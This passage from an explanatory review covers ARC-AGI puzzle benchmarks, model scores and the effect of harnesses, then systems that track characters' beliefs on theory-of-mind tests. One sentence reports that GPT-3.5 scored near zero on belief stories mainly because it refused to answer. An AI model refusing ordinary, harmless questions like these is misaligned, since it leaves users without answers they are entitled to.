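An experiment with much smaller networks shows the same dependence in more detail. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained networks with about one million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the models in most of these tests. Each problem was a string of nested brackets such as `([]{()})`. One of the two tasks was to give the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair, which for this string are `({(`. Some networks learned only the answers, while others also learned to write out intermediate steps, removing one irrelevant pair of brackets at a time until only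 the answer was left.

Networks trained without the steps on strings of a single depth scored almost perfectly at that depth and zero at others. Training on a range of depths helped a lot. The table shows accuracy on depths left out of training.

| Depths left out of training | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 81% | 98% |
| Greatest | 51% | 67% |
| Smallest | 40% | 22% |

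Written steps helped most when the depths missing from training lay between ones the network had seen. When Valle and Reid replaced the steps with meaningless dots, accuracy on these middle depths fell to 4%, so the benefit came from the steps' content, not the extra computation.

The shallow strings in the last row need more written steps than any string in the training data, even though they look easier. All the strings had the same number of brackets, so a shallow one has more irrelevant pairs to remove. The networks had learned a procedure that worked in new cases unless it had to run for much longer than in training.

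## The ARC-AGI puzzles

In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver has to work out an unstated rule, whereas someone adding in base 9 applies an unusual rule they already know. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first set in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on the puzzles, tests commercial models on them and has released two more versions. Language models did very badly on each version when it came out, although people could solve the puzzles.

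### Finding a rule from examples

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid and get every cell right.

In a simple invented example, the first pair starts with a small blue shape on the left and a large red shape on the right, and ends with only the red shape. The rule might be to keep the red shape, the shape on the right or the largest shape. The second pair starts with a large green shape on the left and a small red shape on the right, and ends with only the green shape. Of these, only the last rule fits both pairs. The unpaired grid contains a yellow shape of four cells, a red one of six and a blue one of nine, so the solver should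 erase the yellow and red shapes and leave the blue one where it is.

Solving the puzzles takes no schooling, only basic ideas, such as that neighbouring cells of the same colour form an object. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains why memorisation should not help much. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the solution to one doesn't solve the next, and each has too few examples for a model to find a statistical pattern. The foundation also keeps the puzzles it uses for scoring private.

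Chollet based the design on the definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. A program that plays Go better than any person after millions of practice games is very skilful, but may not be very intelligent in this sense, because it might need millions more games to learn anything else.

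ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1 but has harder rules. A puzzle may apply several rules in sequence, or use shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from 30 for ARC-AGI-1. According to the foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. These results show that people can solve the puzzles, but not that a typical person would score 100%.

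### Games without instructions

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, are small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and guess that the aim is to get the block onto a marked square. If nothing happens when the block gets there, the player needs a new guess. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

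In the grid puzzles, the solver has all the evidence from the start. Here the player has to choose moves that will reveal something, so ARC Prize scores models by how few moves they need. If *a* is the number of actions the model takes to finish a level and *h* is the median number for the people who finished it, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that never finishes scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating people is capped. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so even the slowest finish scores 4%. Slow play alone therefore can't bring a total below 1%, and a model with a total that low must have failed nearly every level.

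ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't score that high. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### The scores so far

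GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). That five-point gain reflects four years of changes to size, training data and post-training combined. ARC Prize recorded 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also had no reasoning training, and 18% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which took more than ten times as long per puzzle. The test had only 100 puzzles, so the four-point difference between these two models could easily be chance.

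Scores jumped in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize estimates that the lower score cost about $26 a puzzle and the higher one $4,560, based on the later price of a related model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle to solve them. Much simpler programs were also catching up by then. A large collection of competition entries could together score 81% on the private puzzles.

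Chollet expected ARC-AGI-2 to bring o3's score below 30%. In May 2025, he and his colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%, although OpenAI had by then released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize tested in December. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

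Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1%. The Decoder also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July and that Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%.

The next results depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game, which developers call a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. According to ARC Prize, the provider adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, such as keeping the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarising a long game. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) with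 later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% or 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (by December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 scored 79% according to Mowshowitz's November review and 81.2% according to Faisal's December article. Either figure makes it the highest-scoring model on the standard harness.

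ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Competitors have to use open software that runs offline on limited hardware. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24% the year before, and three other teams also passed 85%. The best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

### Size and practice

The published results separate some possible causes of these gains much better than others. The effect of parameter count is among the hardest to judge, because the companies with the best scores do not publish it. After o3's result, Chollet argued that nobody could have achieved it by training a larger GPT-4 on more data. The foundation added in March 2026 that the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first. This is good evidence that parameters and training data are not enough on their own, but it does not show how much a larger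 model gains once it does reason.

A high score in the competition doesn't require an enormous model. The 2025 winner on ARC-AGI-2 had only 4 billion parameters but scored 24%, far above o3's 3%. Its designers had trained it on artificial puzzles of the same kind and used test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. In 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. But the designers built both systems for these puzzles, and a small specialized model can beat a large general one on them without being better at unfamiliar tasks.

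Practice also makes o3's success hard to interpret. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training when it published the result, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of the success came from o3's general reasoning training and how much from practice on ARC puzzles. The scored puzzles were private and had different rules, so o3 could not have remembered their answers, but it could have learned which kinds of rules puzzle designers tend to choose.

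A developer can extend this kind of practice well beyond the public puzzles by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, most of the private puzzles will resemble something the model has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. It cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle. The prompt represented colours as numbers and never mentioned ARC, but Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

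Gemini had evidently seen material about ARC, but this is only weak evidence that the exposure raised its score, because such material is all over the internet and knowing the colour code doesn't solve a puzzle. A better test would compare two copies of a model, one trained with ARC-like puzzles and one without, on the same private set. A company could run this test fairly easily, but outsiders can't run it on a closed model.

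### Thinking time

ARC Prize tested o3 on its private puzzles with two amounts of computation, 6 attempts per puzzle and 1,024. The token counts work out to about 56,000 per attempt in both cases, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer reasoning in each one. The score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%, which roughly halved the errors but took about 170 times as much computation.

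GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the value of thinking can depend on the harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points. It also lowered the total cost from about $38,000 to $26,000, perhaps because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. The gains shrank at the highest effort levels, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as the usual pattern. With the provider adapter, effort made almost no difference.

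OpenAI's explanation for the low scores of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would account for this. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Longer thinking may mostly help a model reconstruct what it has lost. It's less clear why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, and ARC Prize offers no explanation.

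### The surrounding software

OpenAI tested its explanation on the 25 public games. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning and summarise old moves, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. The parameters were the same, so the difference must have come from the harness. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a larger difference in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

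The Decoder presented Sol's 38.3% as beating Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores probably aren't comparable. Sol's score is from the public games, which are easier, while Opus 5's appears to be from the private games. Opus 5 had quadrupled the previous record, which fits Sol's earlier 7.8% on the private games.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers did not forget their own thoughts after each move. Chollet accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the settings and costs are reported clearly. On that view, GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is a real result. Its drop to 70.3% on the standard harness is also real, but it is a different kind of failure from those in Ullman's stories,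 because removing a model's memory makes a game harder, while making an opaque bag transparent should not make it harder to say what someone believes.

Harnesses can do much more than preserve memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this harness scored 99% on the public games. The score was somewhat higher because they ran Opus 4.8 first, used Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80%, and kept the better result.

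A more serious problem is that anyone can study the public games while designing a harness. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the others. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and control a game well enough to win. Together, the two results suggest that the harness supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others. This is the same weakness as a shortcut, except that people had written part of it.

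Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that combines several of these causes and runs on an open model with 176 billion parameters. On ARC-AGI-2, several copies write and test programs for the same puzzle, and another step revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each copy tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The best versions scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboards. One of the chosen entries in each track was also trained further with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the whole combination rather than any single part, but an account of a finished system can't show how much each part contributed without tests that remove the parts one at a time.

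### Failure on each new version, and faster success

People draw opposite conclusions from this history. Some think each new version has shown that the earlier success was narrow. They argue that if o3 had acquired a general ability to find rules, its score should not have fallen from over 75% to 3% when the rules got harder but the grids stayed the same.

The size of that fall overstates the problem. People also found ARC-AGI-2 harder and needed ten times as long, and the two scores came from different versions of o3. Errors also compound when a puzzle has several rules, as they do over the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that finds a single rule 75% of the time would find three independent ones only 42% of the time. That is still far above 3%, so the extra rules don't explain the whole fall. But ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models. As long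 as such tasks exist, models will almost always score low on a new version at first, even if they are getting better at most unfamiliar tasks.

Another interpretation is that models are generalising better, since each version of the benchmark has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 reached 87.5%, ARC-AGI-2 lasted 20 months before GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%.

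Part of this speed comes from the change of harness, but the best score on the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 62.7% over those months, which is strong evidence that the models themselves improved. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median is a demanding standard because it excludes everyone who failed to finish the level. The result contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that models would need many more moves than people even when they could win.

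How soon models reach a high score also depends on how hard people try. The first ARC competition drew 913 teams in 2020, and the two in 2026 drew 8,466. Leading companies now report ARC results when they release a model, which gives them a reason to train models on similar tasks. ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones to limit the value of such training, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The ARC-AGI-3 score also counts only moves within a game, so it leaves out any experience with similar games, which Chollet's definition would count against a model's efficiency.

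Even with heavy practice, a model that wins nearly all of 55 private games without instructions can do something GPT-4o could not. The evidence therefore favours real improvement on new rules over memorisation alone. How far the improvement extends is much less certain. ARC Prize does not call Astra generally intelligent, and points out that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, found the result impressive but wrote that the key question is how robust the ability is.

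Researchers could help answer that question by changing games a model has already won. They could swap the keys, recolour the objects or reverse one rule halfway through, then count how many extra moves the model and a person each need to adjust. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra includes no such test. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of old ones. Low scores on those tasks would be harder to interpret, because many people may find them difficult too.

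## Systems that track beliefs explicitly

On ARC-AGI-3, models scored much higher when the surrounding software preserved their notes and reasoning. Several research groups have tried a similar approach to theory of mind. In their systems, a fixed procedure tracks what each character knows, and the language model does smaller jobs, such as reading a sentence or judging how likely an action is.

### A separate graph for each character

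Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, argued that scale alone would not give models theory of mind. Stories rarely spell out what each character believes, so a model trained on them gets few examples of the reasoning that readers do. Training on belief stories specifically didn't look promising either, because computers generate most of them from a few templates, and a model can learn the templates instead of how to reason about beliefs. Sclar and colleagues therefore built SymbolicToM, which records characters' beliefs outside the model.

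In the SymbolicToM paper's example, Alice puts some celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob moves it to a box in the same room while she is away. Asked where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery, ChatGPT incorrectly answered the box. SymbolicToM keeps separate graphs for the real world, each character's beliefs, and what each character thinks another believes. The table shows where each graph places the celery.

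| Event | Real world | Alice's beliefs | Bob's beliefs | What Bob thinks Alice believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the celery in the basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Alice leaves | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Bob moves the celery | box | basket | box | basket |

After each sentence, a language model generates a description of the result, such as "The celery is in the box", and other software turns this into a link between two items. The system assumes that everyone in the same place witnesses the event, and updates a graph only if all the characters that graph concerns are witnesses. To answer the question, it gives the model only the sentences that correspond to the last graph in the table, along with the question of where the celery is.

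Sclar and colleagues tested this on stories with new structures. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with SymbolicToM. The last column is for questions about third-order beliefs in the three-character stories.

| Model | Two stories joined | Three characters | Four containers | Third-order beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw 3B | 8 → 89 | 12 → 71 | 30 → 70 | 13 → 85 |
| LLaMA 7B | 17 → 99 | 17 → 92 | 17 → 88 | 22 → 90 |
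| LLaMA 13B | 26 → 78 | 36 → 84 | 37 → 84 | 39 → 95 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 86 → 76 | 51 → 96 | 68 → 100 | 32 → 97 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 69 → 93 | 59 → 100 | 52 → 100 | 62 → 100 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 37 → 84 | 39 → 81 | 57 → 73 | 28 → 89 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 20 → 92 | 25 → 91 | 39 → 90 | 19 → 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 48 → 99 | 8 → 100 |
| GPT-4 | 58 → 100 | 62 → 100 | 97 → 100 | 26 → 100 |

By comparison, a version of Curie trained on 6,000 ordinary belief stories scored 98.5% on stories of that kind but 51%, 68% and 32% on the first three kinds of altered story.

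Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. GPT-3.5 started near zero mainly because it refused to answer, and GPT-3 generated the result of each action for all the models, so even the smallest relied on a much larger one. Models gained less where they already did well, as GPT-4 did with four containers, but GPT-4 still gained 74 points on third-order questions.

These results show that explicit graphs help, but not that larger models will always need them. Steele et al. and Sahin et al. found internal mechanisms that count against the stronger claim, since ordinary training had evidently given the models they studied some way to keep a belief separate from reality.

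SymbolicToM makes more mistakes when sentences are worded unusually. It also assumes that a story is in chronological order and that people see everything that happens where they are. The second assumption is reasonable when someone is in a room, but not when they are "in the USA". *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the original version works only on ToMi, a set of transfer stories with fixed sentence forms. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer system that uses probabilities for beliefs and lets them influence one another.

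Some ToMi stories leave readers to infer where a container is. In one template, Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves an object in the front yard. When Oliver put a hat in a box, 80% of the people Sclar and colleagues asked gave the official answer about Ethan's belief. When he put an apple in a pantry, only 20% did, probably because the others assumed that the pantry was in the kitchen, where Ethan would see the apple. SymbolicToM has no such common sense, so Sclar and colleagues added sentences saying where each container was.

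### Removing what the character could not know

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much simpler method, SimToM, which needs only two prompts. Suppose a woman making a customer's latte fills a cup with whole milk, a man secretly replaces it with oat milk, and she adds cinnamon. The model must say which latte she believes the customer received. The first prompt asks the model which events she knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the question. Because those events exclude the swap, the only milk they mention is whole milk.

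The table shows percentage accuracy on false-belief questions. BigToM's stories are more natural than ToMi's and include many kinds of change besides moved objects.

| Model | ToMi: direct | Chain of thought | SimToM | BigToM: direct | Chain of thought | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28 | 24 | 40 | 48 | 32 | 71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 17 | 36 | 41 | 52 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 34 | 81 | 41 | 56 | 71 |
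| GPT-4 | 26 | 74 | 88 | 89 | 93 | 92 |

SimToM gave GPT-4 no advantage over chain of thought on BigToM, but GPT-4 had little room to improve there, and Gandhi and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write the stories. On ToMi, where GPT-4 made more mistakes, it scored 14 points higher with SimToM than with chain of thought.

Doing both steps in one prompt helped much less. When people wrote the list of what each character knew, the models nearly solved the tests, so the hard part is deciding what a character knows. GPT-4 also failed at this with transparent bags.

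SimToM can fail when a story doesn't say whether a character noticed a change and the reader has to infer it from what the character does next, as in some BigToM stories. Zhang and colleagues found that SimToM raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75% when the character held a false belief, but lowered it from 63.5% to 25% on the controls, where the belief was true. SimToM's first prompt probably removes the change from the story whenever the text doesn't explicitly say that the character saw it.

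In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried several prompts of this kind, including versions of SimToM and SymbolicToM, on newer open models. On HiToM, the best prompt added 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2 for GPT-OSS 20B. Giving the models example questions and answers from related stories added 19, 20 and 7 points, respectively. But the examples may have taught the models a pattern in the test, and they lowered GPT-OSS's score on another test, OpenToM, by 7 points.

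### Inferring beliefs from actions

Bayesian inverse planning works backwards from what someone does to the beliefs and goals that would make the action sensible. In its simplest form, the formula is

P(b, g | a, s) ∝ P(a | b, g) · P(b | s) · P(g).

Here b is a belief, g a goal, a the action and s the situation. The symbol ∝ means the results must be divided by their total to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the chance that someone with this belief and goal would take the action. The other two are the chances of the belief and the goal before seeing the action.

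In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Mark is looking for a salmon and is about to open the microwave. Suppose that, before taking this action into account, there is a 30% chance he thinks the salmon is inside. If he thinks it is, he opens the microwave with probability 80%, and if he doesn't, with probability 5%. The chance that he thinks the salmon is inside then rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24/0.275, or 87%.

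Now suppose that Mark is equally likely to want a cup, in which case he opens the microwave 30% of the time, whatever he believes about the salmon. For the salmon goal, the products are half as large as before, 0.12 and 0.0175. For the cup goal, they are 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.045 and 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. The four products sum to 0.2875, so the chance that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave is only (0.12 + 0.045)/0.2875, or 57%. The chance that he wants the salmon is (0.12 + 0.0175)/0.2875, or 48%.

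In AutoToM, a language model proposes the possible beliefs and goals and estimates the probabilities. The full formula also includes what the person observed and believed earlier:

P(b | s) = Σ P(b | b′, o) · P(o | s) · P(b′),

where o is an observation, b′ is the earlier belief, and the sum covers every combination of the two. AutoToM starts with the last event and as few of these variables as possible, then adds more variables or earlier events if the answer is too uncertain. For example, a florist sees fresh roses, and a monkey damages them without her knowledge. AutoToM first gives a 50% chance that she thinks they are still fresh. When it takes into account that she wants a beautiful bouquet and goes on arranging these roses, the figure rises to 97%.

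AutoToM raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 77% to 88% on ToMi, from 82% to 87% on BigToM and from 50% to 73% on HiToM. Accuracy rose most on MMToM-QA, where someone searches a home for an object, from 44% to 76%. On MuMA-ToM, which involves two people interacting, it rose from 64% to 81%. AutoToM calls the language model about 30 times per question. SimToM scored only two points lower on HiToM, at 71%, so AutoToM's much greater complexity brought no clear advantage there.

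Zhang and colleagues used only GPT-4o, but Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, also ran AutoToM on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. AutoToM raised the Qwen2.5 models' scores by 12 points on MMToM-QA and 16 on MuMA-ToM, compared with 32 and 18 for GPT-4o. The gain therefore does not always shrink as the underlying model improves, perhaps because a better model also estimates the probabilities better. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes another variant, in which a small model trained on theory of mind adjusts a larger model's estimates.

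These systems do poorly when their variables don't suit the story. BIP-ALM, an earlier system whose designers chose the variables by hand, scored 77% on MMToM-QA but 34% on MuMA-ToM. AutoToM is more flexible, but it can still overlook a relevant variable, propose irrelevant beliefs or misjudge the probabilities of similar beliefs. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that a system's answer also depends on which observations, actions and remarks it uses for each estimate.

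### Competing guesses and a separate checker

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea without fixed variables. Its method, thought tracing, has a model write four guesses about a character's thoughts in ordinary English. After each action, the model updates the guesses and rates how likely the action would be if each one were true. If the ratings are 90% for one guess and 10% for each of the other three, the first gets a weight of 0.9/1.2, or 75%. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the method copies likely ones and drops unlikely ones. It then adds a weighted summary to the story, and the model uses this to answer questions.

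The table shows accuracy on a reworded version of ToMi, in per cent, without and with thought tracing.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 → 85 | 81 → 68 | 60 → 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 → 62 | 70 → 81 | 57 → 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44 → 83 | 66 → 66 | 55 → 74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39 → 63 | 76 → 86 | 57 → 74 |

GPT-4o again did worse on true-belief questions, but the two open models improved on both kinds of question. Extra computation therefore does not always lower true-belief scores, although longer thinking did lower them for o3-mini on the same questions. The gains were less consistent on other tests. On MMToM-QA, thought tracing lowered Llama's score from 47% to 44% unless Llama also used chain of thought, and o1 scored 76.5%, higher than any model with thought tracing. Kim and colleagues did not test models of different sizes from the same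 family.

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has a small model write up to 1,024 step-by-step accounts of what a story's characters believe, and a second model scores the steps. The second model was trained on 20,000 generated stories with labels from dynamic epistemic logic. In this logic, people believe a statement if it is true in every situation they consider possible. If Mary moves chocolate from a drawer to a table while John is away, the chocolate is still in the drawer in every situation John considers possible.

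| Model | HiToM | Kosinski's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 44.3% → 60.0% | 21.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% → 64.5% | 18.1% → 40.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.1% → 84.5% | 84.4% → 89.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% → 87.0% | 84.8% → 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% → 60.9% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4% → 81.0% | – |

Kosinski's stories are the better test of robustness, because the second model had trained on stories like HiToM's. On them, the gain shrank from 22.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 4 at 8 billion. The system removed a similar share of errors at each size from 1.7 billion up (27% at 1.7 billion, 32% at 4 billion and 26% at 8 billion), so the larger models gained fewer points mainly because they had fewer errors to correct. It removed only 8% of the 0.6-billion model's errors, perhaps because that model rarely wrote a correct account for the checker to choose.

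Taking a majority vote among the accounts did not help, so the gain came from the checker, which has 8 billion parameters and makes the system much larger than most models in the table. Wu and colleagues also used the best of four scoring rules for each question, which would inflate the results if they chose the rule after seeing which answers were correct.

### One person's view inside another's

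*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on nested beliefs. In the earlier example, Anna moves Ben's keys from a drawer to a bag, and Ben secretly watches through a window. To find out what Anna thinks Ben believes, the paper's system, RecToM, first reconstructs the story as Anna knows it, which includes the move but not Ben at the window. It then reconstructs what Ben would know within Anna's version. He left before the move, so the answer is the drawer. Whenever a character misses an event, RecToM carries forward that character's last known belief.

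The table compares RecToM with chain of thought and SimToM. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave.

| Model | HiToM: chain of thought | SimToM | RecToM | FANToM: chain of thought | SimToM | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | 89.8% | 100% | 88.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 91.3% | 98.5% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.5% | 90.8% | 100% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
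| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0% | 83.8% | 99.5% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 86.1% |

GPT-5.4 already scored 99% on BigToM with chain of thought, and RecToM added half a point. Gemma 4, the weakest model on that test, gained 6 points. Explicit tracking still helped models from 2026, but mostly on tests where their scores were not already near the maximum. Part of the benefit may come from extra computation, since GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens per HiToM question with RecToM and 600 with chain of thought.

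Lei and colleagues also removed parts of the system. Scores fell by at most 1.5 points when the language model, rather than a program, updated the record. They fell by between 4 and 11 points on HiToM when the record of where people and objects were was removed, so keeping a record mattered more than having a program update it.

The perfect scores on HiToM are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhong and colleagues found that a simple rule, based on where the object was when the first person named in the question left, answers 95% of the questions correctly. RecToM doesn't use this rule, but a system that did would score almost as well on HiToM.

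RecToM also depends on the task description for rules about who can see what. Under HiToM's rules, people see only what happens in the room they are in. Ben saw the move from outside the room, so the system would answer correctly about Anna's view of Ben but wrongly about Ben himself. Many of its FANToM errors were similar, such as treating someone who heard only the end of a conversation as having heard all of it. Lei and colleagues prove that the beliefs RecToM constructs obey a standard logic, so no character believes both a statement and its opposite. This can't correct a mistake about what someone saw.

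PDDL-Mind, the system in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), uses a program to track the effects of actions. It normally starts with definitions of the possible actions, but in one version the language model writes them.

### Changing the training instead

Another option is to train a model on belief questions and let it answer without a separate system for tracking beliefs. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to do this. A model with half a billion parameters improved from 24% to 86% on HiToM's fourth-order questions, although it was trained only on questions up to third order. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.5% on HiToM overall, ahead of GPT-4o.

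The shortcut in HiToM offers a less impressive explanation, since the same rule works at any depth. To see how common shortcuts are, Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to propose simple rules for eight tests, and counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 points. They also looked for surface clues, such as the length of the correct option. They found shortcuts in four tests: ToMi, HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Much of the evidence for the explicit systems comes from the first three.

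Training a model on one theory-of-mind test can make it worse at another. Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on that test from 50% to 93%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 62% to 94%. But their HiToM scores fell by similar amounts, from 39% to 31% for the smaller model and from 44% to 35% for the larger.

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues trained models on tests in which they had found no shortcuts. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering and were rewarded for correct answers. On OpenToM, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 41% to 83% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 46% to 89%. Fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 77% and 83%. The next table shows how the 7-billion-parameter models did on questions unlike those in their training.

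| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning on answers | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, second-order questions after first-order training | 46% | 65% | 74% |
| ToMATO, second-order questions after first-order training | 62% | 82% | 85% |
| MMToM-QA, new settings such as a medieval castle | 48% | 69% | 81% |
| OpenToM, with a detail reversed | 46% | 66% | 81% |
| ToMATO, with a detail reversed | 68% | 74% | 85% |
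| ExploreToM, after training on OpenToM | 62% | 64% | 71% |
| ToMATO, after training on OpenToM | 68% | 57% | 70% |

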